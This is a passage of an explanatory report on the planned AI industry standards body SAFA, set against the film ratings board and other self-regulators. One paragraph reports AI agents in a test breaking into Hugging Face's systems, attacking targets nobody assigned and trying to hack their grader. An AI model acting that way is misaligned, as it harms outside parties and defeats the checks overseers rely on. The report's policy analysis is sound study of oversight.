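# Industry self-regulation for AI: the film ratings model and the risk that the regulator serves its members

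## What an industry self-regulator is, and what AI companies have proposed

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry create a body that writes, applies or enforces rules for them. The practice is old and common. In the United States, a board that the major film studios set up decides which films get an R rating, and a private organisation of brokerage firms can bar a stockbroker from the trade for life. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and advertisers have also created such bodies, some of which a government agency oversees.

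In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began planning a self-regulator. On 24 September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) were pressing ahead with their own safety standards body, without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

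AI companies know their own technology better than most outsiders do, and they can afford the experts and computing power that testing requires. They also have a financial interest in every decision a self-regulator would make. The argument about SAFA is largely about whether their knowledge and resources matter more than that financial interest, and several older industries have decades of relevant experience.

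### The basic terms

A trade association is an organisation that firms in one industry fund and govern to advance their common interests, usually by lobbying. One example is the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major US film studios. A trade association can create a self-regulator, which is supposed to restrain the association's members rather than argue for them.

A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its member firms. US securities law uses the term more narrowly, for a body that registers with a government agency and works under that agency's supervision. In supervised self-regulation, a public agency approves the private body's rules, reviews its decisions and can step in.

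Critics of these bodies warn of capture, in which a regulator systematically serves the firms it regulates rather than the public. Government regulators can also be captured, for instance when officials expect to work for the industry later. Capture differs from member control, which is the power of regulated firms over a body's board, budget, staff or rules. Firms that control a body may still want it to be strict, because one reckless member can provoke public anger or new laws that affect them all.

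A cartel is a group of rivals who agree to limit competition among themselves or keep others out. On 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming one under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

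### Four jobs, and four kinds of body

A regulator writes rules, tests products or inspects firms, judges whether firms have kept to the rules, and punishes those that have not. A body may do only some of these jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. Those evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. Their role as described is inspection, with no power to fine the company or stop a release. They would have to rely on publicity, or on another body that can act on their findings.

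The table sets out four kinds of body in order of how much public power each one has behind it.

| Kind of body | Example | Writes rules | Tests or inspects | Judges | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club of firms | Frontier Model Forum (AI) | Recommends practices | Leaves testing to members | No | No |
| Ratings board | Classification and Rating Administration, or CARA (films) | Yes, with the studios' and cinema owners' associations | Watches each film submitted | Assigns the rating | Can revoke a rating; cinemas enforce the age limits |
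| Supervised SRO | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA (brokers) | Yes, mostly with government approval | Examines member firms | Yes, with appeal to a government agency | Fines, suspends and expels |
| Public agency | Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (US securities markets) | Yes, with the force of law | Yes | Yes, alongside the courts | Yes, partly through the courts |

The more public power a self-regulator has, the harder it is for a company to stay outside it. An AI company can leave the Frontier Model Forum without breaking any law. A film-maker can release a film without a rating, though many cinemas will not show it. Federal law generally requires US brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA.

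### The AI proposals, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. These are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, though who decides where that level begins is disputed. The Forum's members share research and agree on recommended practices. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, SAFA's planners want a body with more power to act than the Forum, which could take a direct part in testing.

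Proposals for something stronger than a club became more common in 2026. In April, Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, published a proposal for a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI. In June, several companies, including Google, published their own policy frameworks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei wrote that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier, but by 2026 were writing most of the code at the big AI developers. A standard reason for letting a private body make rules is that technology changes faster than legislatures act, and a private body can change its rules without waiting for Congress.

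Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, relayed a Financial Times report that the US government was meanwhile negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models, building on an executive order that President Trump had signed in June.

The SAFA plan developed from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). He proposed a new American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most capable models before release. The Chinese financial site 金融界 noted that he modelled the body on FINRA and preferred this approach to a new federal agency (2026, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*). Days later the press reported a plan for an AI standards body backed by the US Treasury.

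By early August a rival group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines, called SAFE, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). SAFA, which three companies run, cannot easily present its rules as the industry's while a much larger group is writing different ones.

The White House had considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 attributed the delay to open opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two explanations are compatible, and both trace back to The Information's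 unnamed sources. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government involved itself further. If that is accurate, officials postponed oversight but did not rule it out, which leaves some government backstop, a threat that the state will act if the private body does not. It is unclear how credible that threat is under an administration that dislikes new AI rules.

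The pressure increased in the summer after a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, during a test, broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Amodei described agents attacking targets they had not been asked to attack and trying to hack the program grading them. On 12 September he called on frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The next day, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before he made that call.

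OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. According to The Straits Times, it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. 金融界 attributed the confirmation to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. OpenAI did not confirm a decision to found a body, and CNA's report, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026), described the companies as "considering" a self-regulatory one. Nine days later, another report gave the body a name and a launch date.

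On 29 September the White House endorsed self-regulation in a different form. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
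- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

Three of these layers are inside the company, and none belongs to a shared industry body. The only collective element is a promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord adds no legal duties, although it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had reportedly helped to stall the executive order. Both companies accepted outside audits in principle once the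 audits came without a new regulator.

Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole. So at least one of the three companies behind SAFA wants statutory rules as well as private standards.

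### What is known about SAFA

The public record shows that Hassabis proposed a standards body, that OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, and that six companies signed the White House accord. Nearly all the details about SAFA, including its name, launch date, lack of government oversight and planned work on testing, incident reports and auditors, come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. Stan said The Next Web had not verified The Information's report, and the Chinese accounts mostly retell it, so several articles that agree amount to one source.

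The same caution applies to reports about the leadership. 李 listed people whom the planners had discussed for chief executive, chair and other senior posts. They included Sriram Krishnan, who was an AI adviser in Trump's White House until June; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The planners had also discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, as scientific advisers. They had not yet formally approached some of these people. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job.

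It is unclear whether SAFA formally exists as of early December 2026. The September reports named no appointed leader and no members beyond the three companies, and the launch window they gave runs into 2027.

It is also unclear which of the four kinds of body SAFA would be. The planners modeled it on FINRA, but FINRA answers to the SEC. Without government oversight, SAFA would be closer to the film ratings board. It might have less leverage than that board, since nobody has yet said what would happen to a company that ignored its standards. Stan noted that the reports leave its enforcement powers open. The planners also had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, and 李 reported that some of the planners doubted the center had the resources to keep up.

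The most contentious gap is who would have to submit to evaluation. 李 wrote that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably stay outside the first round, but that they could come under SAFA's standards later. SAFA would also set the thresholds for when a model needs evaluating, so three companies could end up writing the test that their competitors must pass.

### Where the views part

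Supporters and critics of industry-run regulators disagree on three questions, and evidence from other industries bears on each of them.

1. **Does the body favour its members?** It might judge members' products more gently, or write rules that members can meet cheaply and outsiders cannot. Film ratings allow a fairly direct comparison, because major studios and independent film-makers submit the same kind of product to the same board. For AI, the firms with most to fear are those in the position of Cohere, Meta and the open-source developers.

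2. **Do members behave better because they belong?** A good safety record among members proves little by itself, since careful firms may be the likeliest to join. A fair test compares members with similar firms outside, or the same firms before and after they joined.

3. **Can design change either answer?** The choices include who pays, who picks the examiner, who sits on the board, what the public gets to see and whether a government agency can overrule the result. If these choices make little difference, the case for a public agency becomes much stronger. If they make a large difference, then membership, testing and enforcement, which SAFA's planners had still not settled in September, will matter more than whether the body calls itself a self-regulator.

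## How the film ratings board works

The American film industry has rated its own films since 1968, and it has had to settle three questions that are still open for SAFA: who must take part, who does the testing, and what happens to a company that refuses. The current system replaced the industry's first, which was much stricter and depended on the studios owning the cinemas.

### The Production Code, 1930 to 1968

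Chicago gave its police chief the power to review films in 1907, and by 1926 seven states and more than 100 cities had created film censorship boards, according to the MPAA's *G is for Golden* (2018). The studios' association, called the MPA since 2019, published this history for the ratings' fiftieth anniversary. The Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that films were a business without free-speech protection, so studios had to cut different versions for different boards.

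The studios founded their association in 1922 and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it. In 1927 Hays and six other men agreed over lunch on a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", drawn from the scenes that censors usually cut. The list carried no real penalty, and most producers ignored it. In 1929 producers submitted only 21 percent of their scripts for review, according to *Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018), a law review article on film self-regulation. By the end of that year local censors were ordering a record number of cuts, and members of Congress had introduced censorship bills.

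The association adopted the stricter Production Code in 1930 but enforced it loosely until Catholic groups threatened boycotts. In 1934 it set up an office to review scripts and finished films and issue certificates of approval. A member that released a film without a certificate risked a $25,000 fine.

The studios' control of cinemas mattered more than the fine. The five largest studios owned 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in the major cities, and those cinemas agreed to show only films with the seal. Smaller cinemas chose films by their first-run earnings, so a film without a seal had almost no way to reach an audience. By 1948, 95 percent of American films went through the office. The office rejected only about 40 of nearly 6,000 submissions outright between 1935 and 1945, but that figure understates its influence, because producers deleted scenes to get approval.

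Independent producers complained that the office applied the Code differently to the five big studios than to everyone else. Howard Hughes went to court when the association revoked the seal of his western *The Outlaw* over advertisements it had not approved. The judge refused to intervene and called Hughes's motive selfish.

Two Supreme Court decisions undid the system. In 1948 the Court found that the major studios had broken antitrust law, and they had to give up their cinemas. In 1952 it extended free-speech protection to films, which weakened the government censorship the Code was meant to ward off. *Some Like It Hot* violated the Code in 1959 and became one of the year's biggest hits.

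Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Johnson, took over the association in 1966 and wanted to replace the Code. The final push came in the spring of 1968, when the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas film ordinance for vagueness but left cities free to classify films by age under clearer standards. Valenti believed as many as forty local boards were ready to start. In November the studios and cinema owners launched their own age ratings. Valenti also cited changing tastes and the growing number of independent film-makers, but Piepenburg suspects that fear of government was the main reason. The timing supports that view. The industry tightened its system in 1934 and rebuilt it in 1968, both times under a specific outside threat.

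### From submission to rating

CARA tells parents what is in a film, and cinemas use its rating to decide whom to admit. Unlike its predecessor, the Code's office, it does not decide what a film can contain. The MPAA counted 29,791 ratings between 1968 and September 2018.

| Rating | Who may see the film in a cinema | Films, 1968 to September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| G | All ages | 1,574 |
| PG | All ages, but parents should find out about the film first | 5,578 |
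| PG-13 | All ages, with a strong caution for children under 13 | 4,913 |
| R | Under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian | 17,202 |
| NC-17 (X until 1990) | No one aged 17 or under | 524 |

CARA belongs to the MPA, which calls it an independent division. Under the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the MPA's chairman appoints CARA's chair with the agreement of the head of the cinema owners' association (then called NATO, now Cinema United). CARA's chair chooses the raters. Every rater must be a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry. Ordinary raters must have a child between five and fifteen when they join, can serve for up to seven years, and must leave once all their children have turned 21.

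CARA publishes the names of its chair and senior raters but keeps the other raters' names secret so that film-makers and campaigners cannot pressure them. It does not look for experts in child development. Valenti said he wanted people who could "put themselves in the shoes of a parent", since the board's job is to predict how most American parents would rate a film.

A film-maker starts by sending in the film and a fee. CARA's *Film Submissions for Ratings* lists fees of $2,600 to $27,000 for a new feature, depending on the film's cost and the submitting company's size. In dollars, this lets "the little guys pay much less than the bigger guys", as the MPAA has said, but they pay more as a share of the budget. The fee for a film that cost more than $75 million is less than 0.04 percent of its cost, while a producer whose film cost just under $500,000 pays $3,150, or more than 0.6 percent.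 These fees fund the whole board, including its review of advertising.

The raters watch the whole film. At least five must see it, and CARA tries for an odd number to avoid ties, its chair told NBC Los Angeles. Before any discussion, each rater fills in a ballot, which stays confidential. A senior rater then leads the group to a decision, which CARA's *Resources & FAQs* describes as a simple majority vote. The group also writes the short description that appears beside the rating, such as "intense sequences of sci-fi violence".

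Some of the standards are precise. A single use of one of the harsher sexual swear words, as an expletive, requires at least a PG-13, and a second use requires an R unless two-thirds of the raters vote otherwise. The NC-17 standard is much looser. The board asks whether most parents would consider the film "patently too adult" for children. One critic of the system argued in TheWrap's *Is It Time to Retire the NC-17?* that the rating with the harshest penalties should have the clearest guidelines on how to avoid it.

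CARA then offers the film-maker the rating. The film-maker can accept it, edit the film and resubmit it at no extra charge, or appeal. Companies outside the MPA can also withdraw and release the film unrated. Senior raters advise on which scenes to change, and film-makers can ask for guidance as early as the script stage. The board does not have to follow that advice when it votes.

A small cut can be enough to change a film's rating from NC-17 to R. After Curry Barker's horror film *Obsession* premiered at the Toronto film festival in September 2025, Barker learned that it would get an NC-17 because of one scene, in which someone smashes a character's head in. Barker removed a handful of the blows, and the film was released with an R. In SlashFilm's *How Obsession's Director Feels About Cut Scenes To Avoid NC-17 Rating*, Barker recalled being very upset at the time but later finding the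 shorter scene "just as effective" and "just as gruesome". If Barker is right, the cut satisfied the board but made little difference to what a teenager would see.

### Appeals

A film-maker who appeals pays another 10 percent of the fee, or at least $250, and can ask only for the next less restrictive rating. The case goes to an appeals board, on which the MPA's rules give seats to:

- the chief executive of the MPA, who chairs it, and three people from each member studio
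- the head of the cinema owners' association, and up to three people from each of up to eight cinema companies
- the head of the independent producers' association, and up to two people from each of up to four independent companies that have promised to submit all their films for rating
- up to two people from each of up to four organisations outside the film business that know what parents consider suitable

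Each company or organisation has one vote. The MPA had seven member studios in March 2026, so a full board would have 26 votes. Studios, cinema companies and their two associations would hold 17 of them, and organisations outside the industry would hold four. A hearing needs at least nine members, including at least three from the studios' side and three from the cinemas', so an appeal can go ahead with no outsiders voting. Members must stand aside if their company has an interest in the film.

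The board watches the film and hears up to 25 minutes of argument from each side. Both sides may cite other films, but the board receives a formal warning that such comparisons can mislead. Neither side may mention how the rating would affect the film's earnings or how other countries classified it. Up to three observer organisations may attend without speaking or voting. In 2018 two of the observers represented religious groups. Members vote by secret ballot, and two-thirds of them must find a rating "clearly erroneous" to overturn it.

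That threshold kept the NC-17 rating on Brandon Cronenberg's *Infinity Pool*. In October 2022 the board split evenly over the rating, according to a notice on CARA's site (2025), and a tie leaves the rating in place. After months of trimming, an R-rated version reached cinemas in early 2023. *Erotic Movies*, an article on the critic Emanuel Levy's website, estimates that this version was only about five seconds shorter.

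By September 2018, film-makers had appealed only 428 ratings, or 1.4 percent, and had won 165 of those appeals. CARA (2024) reported that they usually appeal fewer than five ratings a year, out of 500 to 600 films. The MPAA treats the low number as a sign that film-makers accept their ratings. The low number could equally mean that they prefer making a few free cuts to attending a hearing they will probably lose. The figures cannot show which explanation is right, because CARA does not publish how many films changed between the first vote and the final rating.

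### Why a voluntary system binds

No law requires a film to be rated, but the member studios have promised to submit every film they release in American cinemas and to show it only with its rating. The promise also covers any company that a member controls. *Obsession* came from Focus Features, according to ComingSoon's *Highly Anticipated 2026 Horror Movie Almost Got an NC-17 Rating*, and Focus is part of Universal, a member. Focus therefore could not release the film in American cinemas unrated, and had to accept the NC-17 rating, appeal it or cut the film.

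*Infinity Pool* came from Neon, which is not a member and could have released the film unrated, but still released a cut version. For independent companies, the pressure to get a rating comes from cinemas, most of which prefer rated films. Piepenburg writes that members of the cinema owners' association, about 85 percent of cinemas, will not show unrated ones, but the source is a 1981 newspaper article. CARA now claims only that "most theaters prefer to exhibit rated films". That preference is still strong enough that many independents submit their films. They submitted 75 percent of the films that CARA rated in 2017, up from 47 percent in 1969, though the increase partly reflects the larger number of independent films.

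The rating also affects how much a film can earn. An NC-17 excludes part of the audience, and some cinemas, newspapers and broadcasters have refused to show or advertise such films. Studios often write a maximum rating into a director's contract. Piepenburg cites figures from the economists Ryan Lampe and Shaun McRae showing that films rated G, PG or PG-13 took an average of $67 million at the American box office between 2000 and 2011, compared with $34 million for films rated R or NC-17. Part of this gap exists because studios spend more on films for a broad audience. The mildest rating is not always best for business, and some producers add a swear word to avoid a G because older children associate it with films for young children.

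The MPA's *Advertising Administration Rules* (2025) require the distributor of a rated film to get approval for every trailer, poster and social media advertisement before using it. The distributor is liable for unapproved material even if the use was accidental or someone else was responsible. The MPA's staff reviewed more than 68,000 pieces of marketing in a single year around 2018. The heads of the MPA and the cinema owners' association decide on penalties for breaking the rules, and their decision is final. They can revoke the film's rating, delay the distributor's other films, or suspend the company from the ratings system for up to 90 days.

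Cinema staff carry out the last step of enforcement at the door. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, members of Congress proposed writing the ratings into law. Cinema owners responded by announcing, with President Clinton, that they would ask young people for photo identification at R-rated films. Federal investigators have since tested how often cinemas turn minors away and found that the rate had risen.

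A body without legal powers can therefore bind companies that never joined it, as long as someone between the producer and the customer refuses unrated products. AI developers mostly sell straight to users through their own websites and apps. App stores, cloud providers and large corporate customers are the closest equivalent to cinemas, and none of them has promised to refuse models that SAFA has not approved.

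### What critics have said, and what changed

The most damaging criticism from a judge came in a case that the association won. In *Miramax Films Corp. v. Motion Picture Assn. of America, Inc* (1990), the distributor Miramax and the director Pedro Almodóvar asked the New York Supreme Court to change the X rating of *Tie Me Up! Tie Me Down!* to an R. They argued that the X was arbitrary and that films from the big studios had received milder ratings for similar content.

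Judge Charles Ramos ruled for the association but used most of the opinion to attack its system. The Los Angeles Times' *A Rational Look at an Irrational System* (1990) quotes him calling the ratings "censorship from within the industry". He objected that the raters had no qualifications beyond having children, and that they condoned violence more readily than sex. In his view, the industry had built the system to create an "illusion of concern for children" while it marketed violent films.

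Two months later the association replaced the X with the NC-17. The Los Angeles Times' *X Film Rating Dropped and Replaced by NC-17* (1990) attributed the change to complaints of censorship from film-makers and critics. The association had never trademarked the X, so pornographers could use it on their own films, and the public came to associate it with pornography. The new name solved that problem, and short explanations began to appear beside R ratings. The change did not address the judge's main objections, since the raters were still parents without special training. A film-maker with the same complaint today would find it harder to reach a judge, because the current rules send disputes to mediation and then binding private arbitration.

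Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006) drew wider attention to the board's secrecy. Dick hired a private investigator to identify the raters, and reported that several of them no longer had young children. Film-makers in the documentary complained that the board treated sex more harshly than violence and gay sex more harshly than straight sex. They also said that the board gave studios more detailed advice on cuts than it gave independents, and that film-makers could not cite other films on appeal. When Dick submitted the documentary itself, the board gave it an NC-17. Dick appealed, lost, and released it unrated.

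In 2007 the MPAA published the names of its senior raters and appointed someone to advise film-makers. It also began to allow references to other films in appeals, and tightened the rule that raters must leave when their children have grown up. The names of ordinary raters stayed secret, and studios and cinema companies kept control of the appeals board. In its 2018 history, the MPAA denied that it rates gay scenes more harshly than straight ones. The documentary made its case by setting chosen clips side by side. This can show that two decisions look inconsistent, but establishing a pattern of favouritism requires statistics on many films.

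Richard Heffner, who chaired the ratings board for two decades, joined the calls for reform after resigning. According to Piepenburg, he thought the system no longer protected children and lacked the selfless leadership that self-regulation needs.

### Film-style ratings for AI

So far, proposals to label AI products the way CARA labels films have mostly concerned children. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films and apps for parents, has published risk ratings of AI products since 2023. Developers can sell their products without its approval, so its ratings work only if parents look them up.

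On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that Instagram accounts for teenagers would show content "guided by" the PG-13 film rating. The Motion Picture Association (MPA) objected the same day, and two weeks later its lawyer told Meta to stop linking its teen accounts and "AI tools" to the film ratings, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Motion Picture Association tells Meta to stop using PG-13*. The MPA argued that no AI or other technical system could reproduce the judgement of its human raters. According to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'*, Meta's communications director replied that the company had never claimed the ratings board would assess Instagram content.

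Meta and the MPA settled their dispute over Instagram's use of the term PG-13 in March 2026. According to the MPA (2026), Meta agreed to use the term much less and to add a disclaimer that the MPA neither rates nor endorses anything on Instagram. Meta kept the content settings. *How Instagram's 'PG-13' Branding for Teens Unraveled* (Finnegan, 2026) quotes Naresh Kilaru, a lawyer for the MPA, who argued that parents who were unhappy with Meta's automated system would start to doubt the film ratings too. The MPA could act because PG-13 is a registered trademark. An AI standards body that registered its own seal could likewise stop developers from awarding it to themselves, without government help.

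The video game industry is a closer precedent for software. Raters at its Entertainment Software Rating Board cannot play every path through a game, so publishers submit the most extreme material and sign a legally enforceable statement that the submission is accurate. If a publisher hides something serious, the board can fine it up to $1 million or order a recall. People who test AI systems face a similar problem on a larger scale, because they cannot try every prompt.

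Film ratings are also an imperfect model for AI because a film is finished when CARA rates it. Every copy in circulation must be identical to the one the raters saw, and a studio that wants to release a version with a different rating must normally withdraw the first one for 90 days. AI developers, by contrast, change models after release by retraining them, connecting them to new tools or altering their instructions, and users can modify open models themselves. A rating given at launch could soon be out of date, so a ratings board for AI would have to keep testing models and would need a rule for when a change is large enough to require a new rating.

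CARA exists to protect children from what they might see in a film, and families can avoid that harm by staying away. But an AI model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms patients who never used it. Cinema owners enforce ratings partly because angry parents complain to them, but the victims of a misused model are usually not the developer's customers, so they lack that leverage. A warning label does little for these victims. They need someone with the power to fix the model, restrict it or keep it off the market, and CARA does not claim such powers over films.

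Using parents as raters, as CARA does, would not work for AI either. Parents are good judges of what other parents would find unsuitable, and any viewer can watch a film and disagree with its rating. But it takes specialists to judge whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the public cannot easily check their work, especially if publishing the test would be dangerous. Many of those specialists work for the AI companies or hope to, so an AI body would struggle to copy CARA's rule that no rater may have ties to the industry.

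## The case for a regulator run by the AI companies

The three companies behind SAFA all argued for government involvement before they planned a body without it. Hassabis wanted federal oversight. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from the start, block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* assigned decisions about frontier risks to representative government and not to "private companies acting alone". Most of the arguments for a company-run body therefore come from people who wanted a supervised one, and some of those arguments hold up better than others without that supervision.

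### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. The body would first choose benchmarks, or standard tests of what a model can do, to decide which models to cover. Any model that reached the thresholds on these tests would count as "Frontier-class", whether open or closed and regardless of its country of origin. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

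Developers would then share each new frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safety limits. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult the developers about the tests at first, but eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

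Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis did not say when this second stage would begin or who would judge whether the tests were good enough. Under the essay's wording, the 30 days are a maximum, so a company could hand over a model a week before launch, although Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) described the period as at least 30 days.

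Industry would provide most of the money, which would pay for specialists and the computing power needed for large-scale testing. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority. The board would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and people from industry, government and the open-source community. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

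### What SAFA would do

SAFA would have four main jobs, according to 李 and 金融界:

- support safety tests by outside organisations before a developer releases a model
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set the qualifications for people and firms that audit models and AI companies

Most of the earlier promises date from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where the major American developers told world leaders that they would keep to their own safety frameworks. Each framework sets levels of risk that trigger extra protections. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that the frameworks share a structure but differ in rigour. A common standard could at least ensure that companies mean the same thing by "high risk".

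In September, SAFA's planners had open questions about membership, enforcement and testing, and had not agreed how to divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some wanted to add to the tests the center already runs. The center has its own access to unreleased models because Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions with the government, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. President Trump has also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board could overlap with both SAFA and the center.

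The people being discussed for SAFA's top posts would give it informal links to government. Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before becoming a White House adviser, and Christiano already advises the Commerce Department's center. But these links would not give SAFA legal force. As reported, SAFA resembles only the first, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, because the second stage requires a government that can keep a model off the American market.

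### Knowledge and money

The argument from knowledge is that only people who understand how frontier models work and fail can write good tests for them, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. If so, the companies should have a large part in writing the tests. Model Republic, though otherwise critical of the companies, grants that there was "a reasonable case" for letting them lead because they understood their systems best.

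This argument depends on the knowledge staying inside the companies, and some of it does not. METR and the government's testers already examine frontier models, and a body that can hire researchers and inspect unreleased models will learn much of what the developers know. Hassabis expected the body he proposed to outgrow the companies' help. His plan supports involving the companies at the beginning, but it gives little reason to keep them in charge.

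The financial argument is that industry should pay for the regulator because it can afford those researchers and the computing power they need. AI companies pay far more than government departments do, and testing a large model takes computing power that few public bodies own. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar organisation that could pay market-rate salaries and whose staff could hold security clearances.

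But companies can pay for a regulator without running it. A government could charge developers a compulsory fee and give the money to a body they do not control. The argument supports a company-run body only if the companies would refuse to pay for any other kind, or Congress would refuse to make them pay.

### Speed

A private body can rewrite its tests whenever its board agrees, while a statute can take years to amend. Google concluded that frontier AI is "moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy", and legislators would find it hard to match Hassabis's quarterly updates.

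Amodei started from the same premise but reached a different conclusion. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with legislation that "moves very slowly", and called for binding rules under which unsafe models could not stay on the market. The two positions differ over what Congress would have to write. A statute that had to contain every test would soon be out of date, but a single law that let an agency set and revise the tests would remove much of the private body's advantage.

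The remaining comparison, between a private board and an agency, depends on how easily the board's members can agree. SAFA's founders are rivals, and a new test may prevent one of them from launching a product without affecting the other two. Private rules can also stay in force after they stop being useful, as the film studios' Production Code did in the 1960s.

### One company's accident

Knowledge, money and speed explain why companies might regulate well, but they do not explain why companies would want to regulate strictly. The argument from shared reputation tries to supply the motive:

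1. Voters, customers and legislators cannot tell which AI companies are careful.
2. When one company has a serious accident, they therefore blame the whole industry, and new laws or lost trust hurt every company in it.
3. No company can prevent its rivals' accidents by being careful itself.
4. So each company has a selfish reason to support a body that makes its rivals careful too.

American nuclear operators reasoned this way when they began inspecting one another's plants. In AI, the nearest test so far is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should "act as if" the incident had happened to it, and added that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worried mainly about a technical danger that all the companies share. A shared danger gives a company reason to care what its rivals do, as a shared reputation does, but the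 reputational reason depends on what the public knows.

The first premise is in tension with another of Amodei's arguments. In the second part of his essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This pressure depends on recruits being able to tell the companies apart.

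Both arguments can be right if engineers know which companies are careful and voters do not. But they have different implications for how much a standards body should publish. If SAFA released each company's test results, the public could start to tell safe companies from unsafe ones. Careful companies would gain customers and recruits, and would have less to fear from a rival's accident. If SAFA kept the results private, an accident at any company could still damage the reputation of all of them.

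A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide accidents together, because an accident that stays secret doesn't damage any company's standing. SAFA's rules on incident reports will therefore matter a great deal, but the September accounts did not explain who would read the reports. A shared reputation also doesn't guarantee that a careless company will cooperate. That company benefits from the trust its rivals' caution earns whether or not it contributes, so the others need some way to punish or exclude it.

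### Being careful without losing ground

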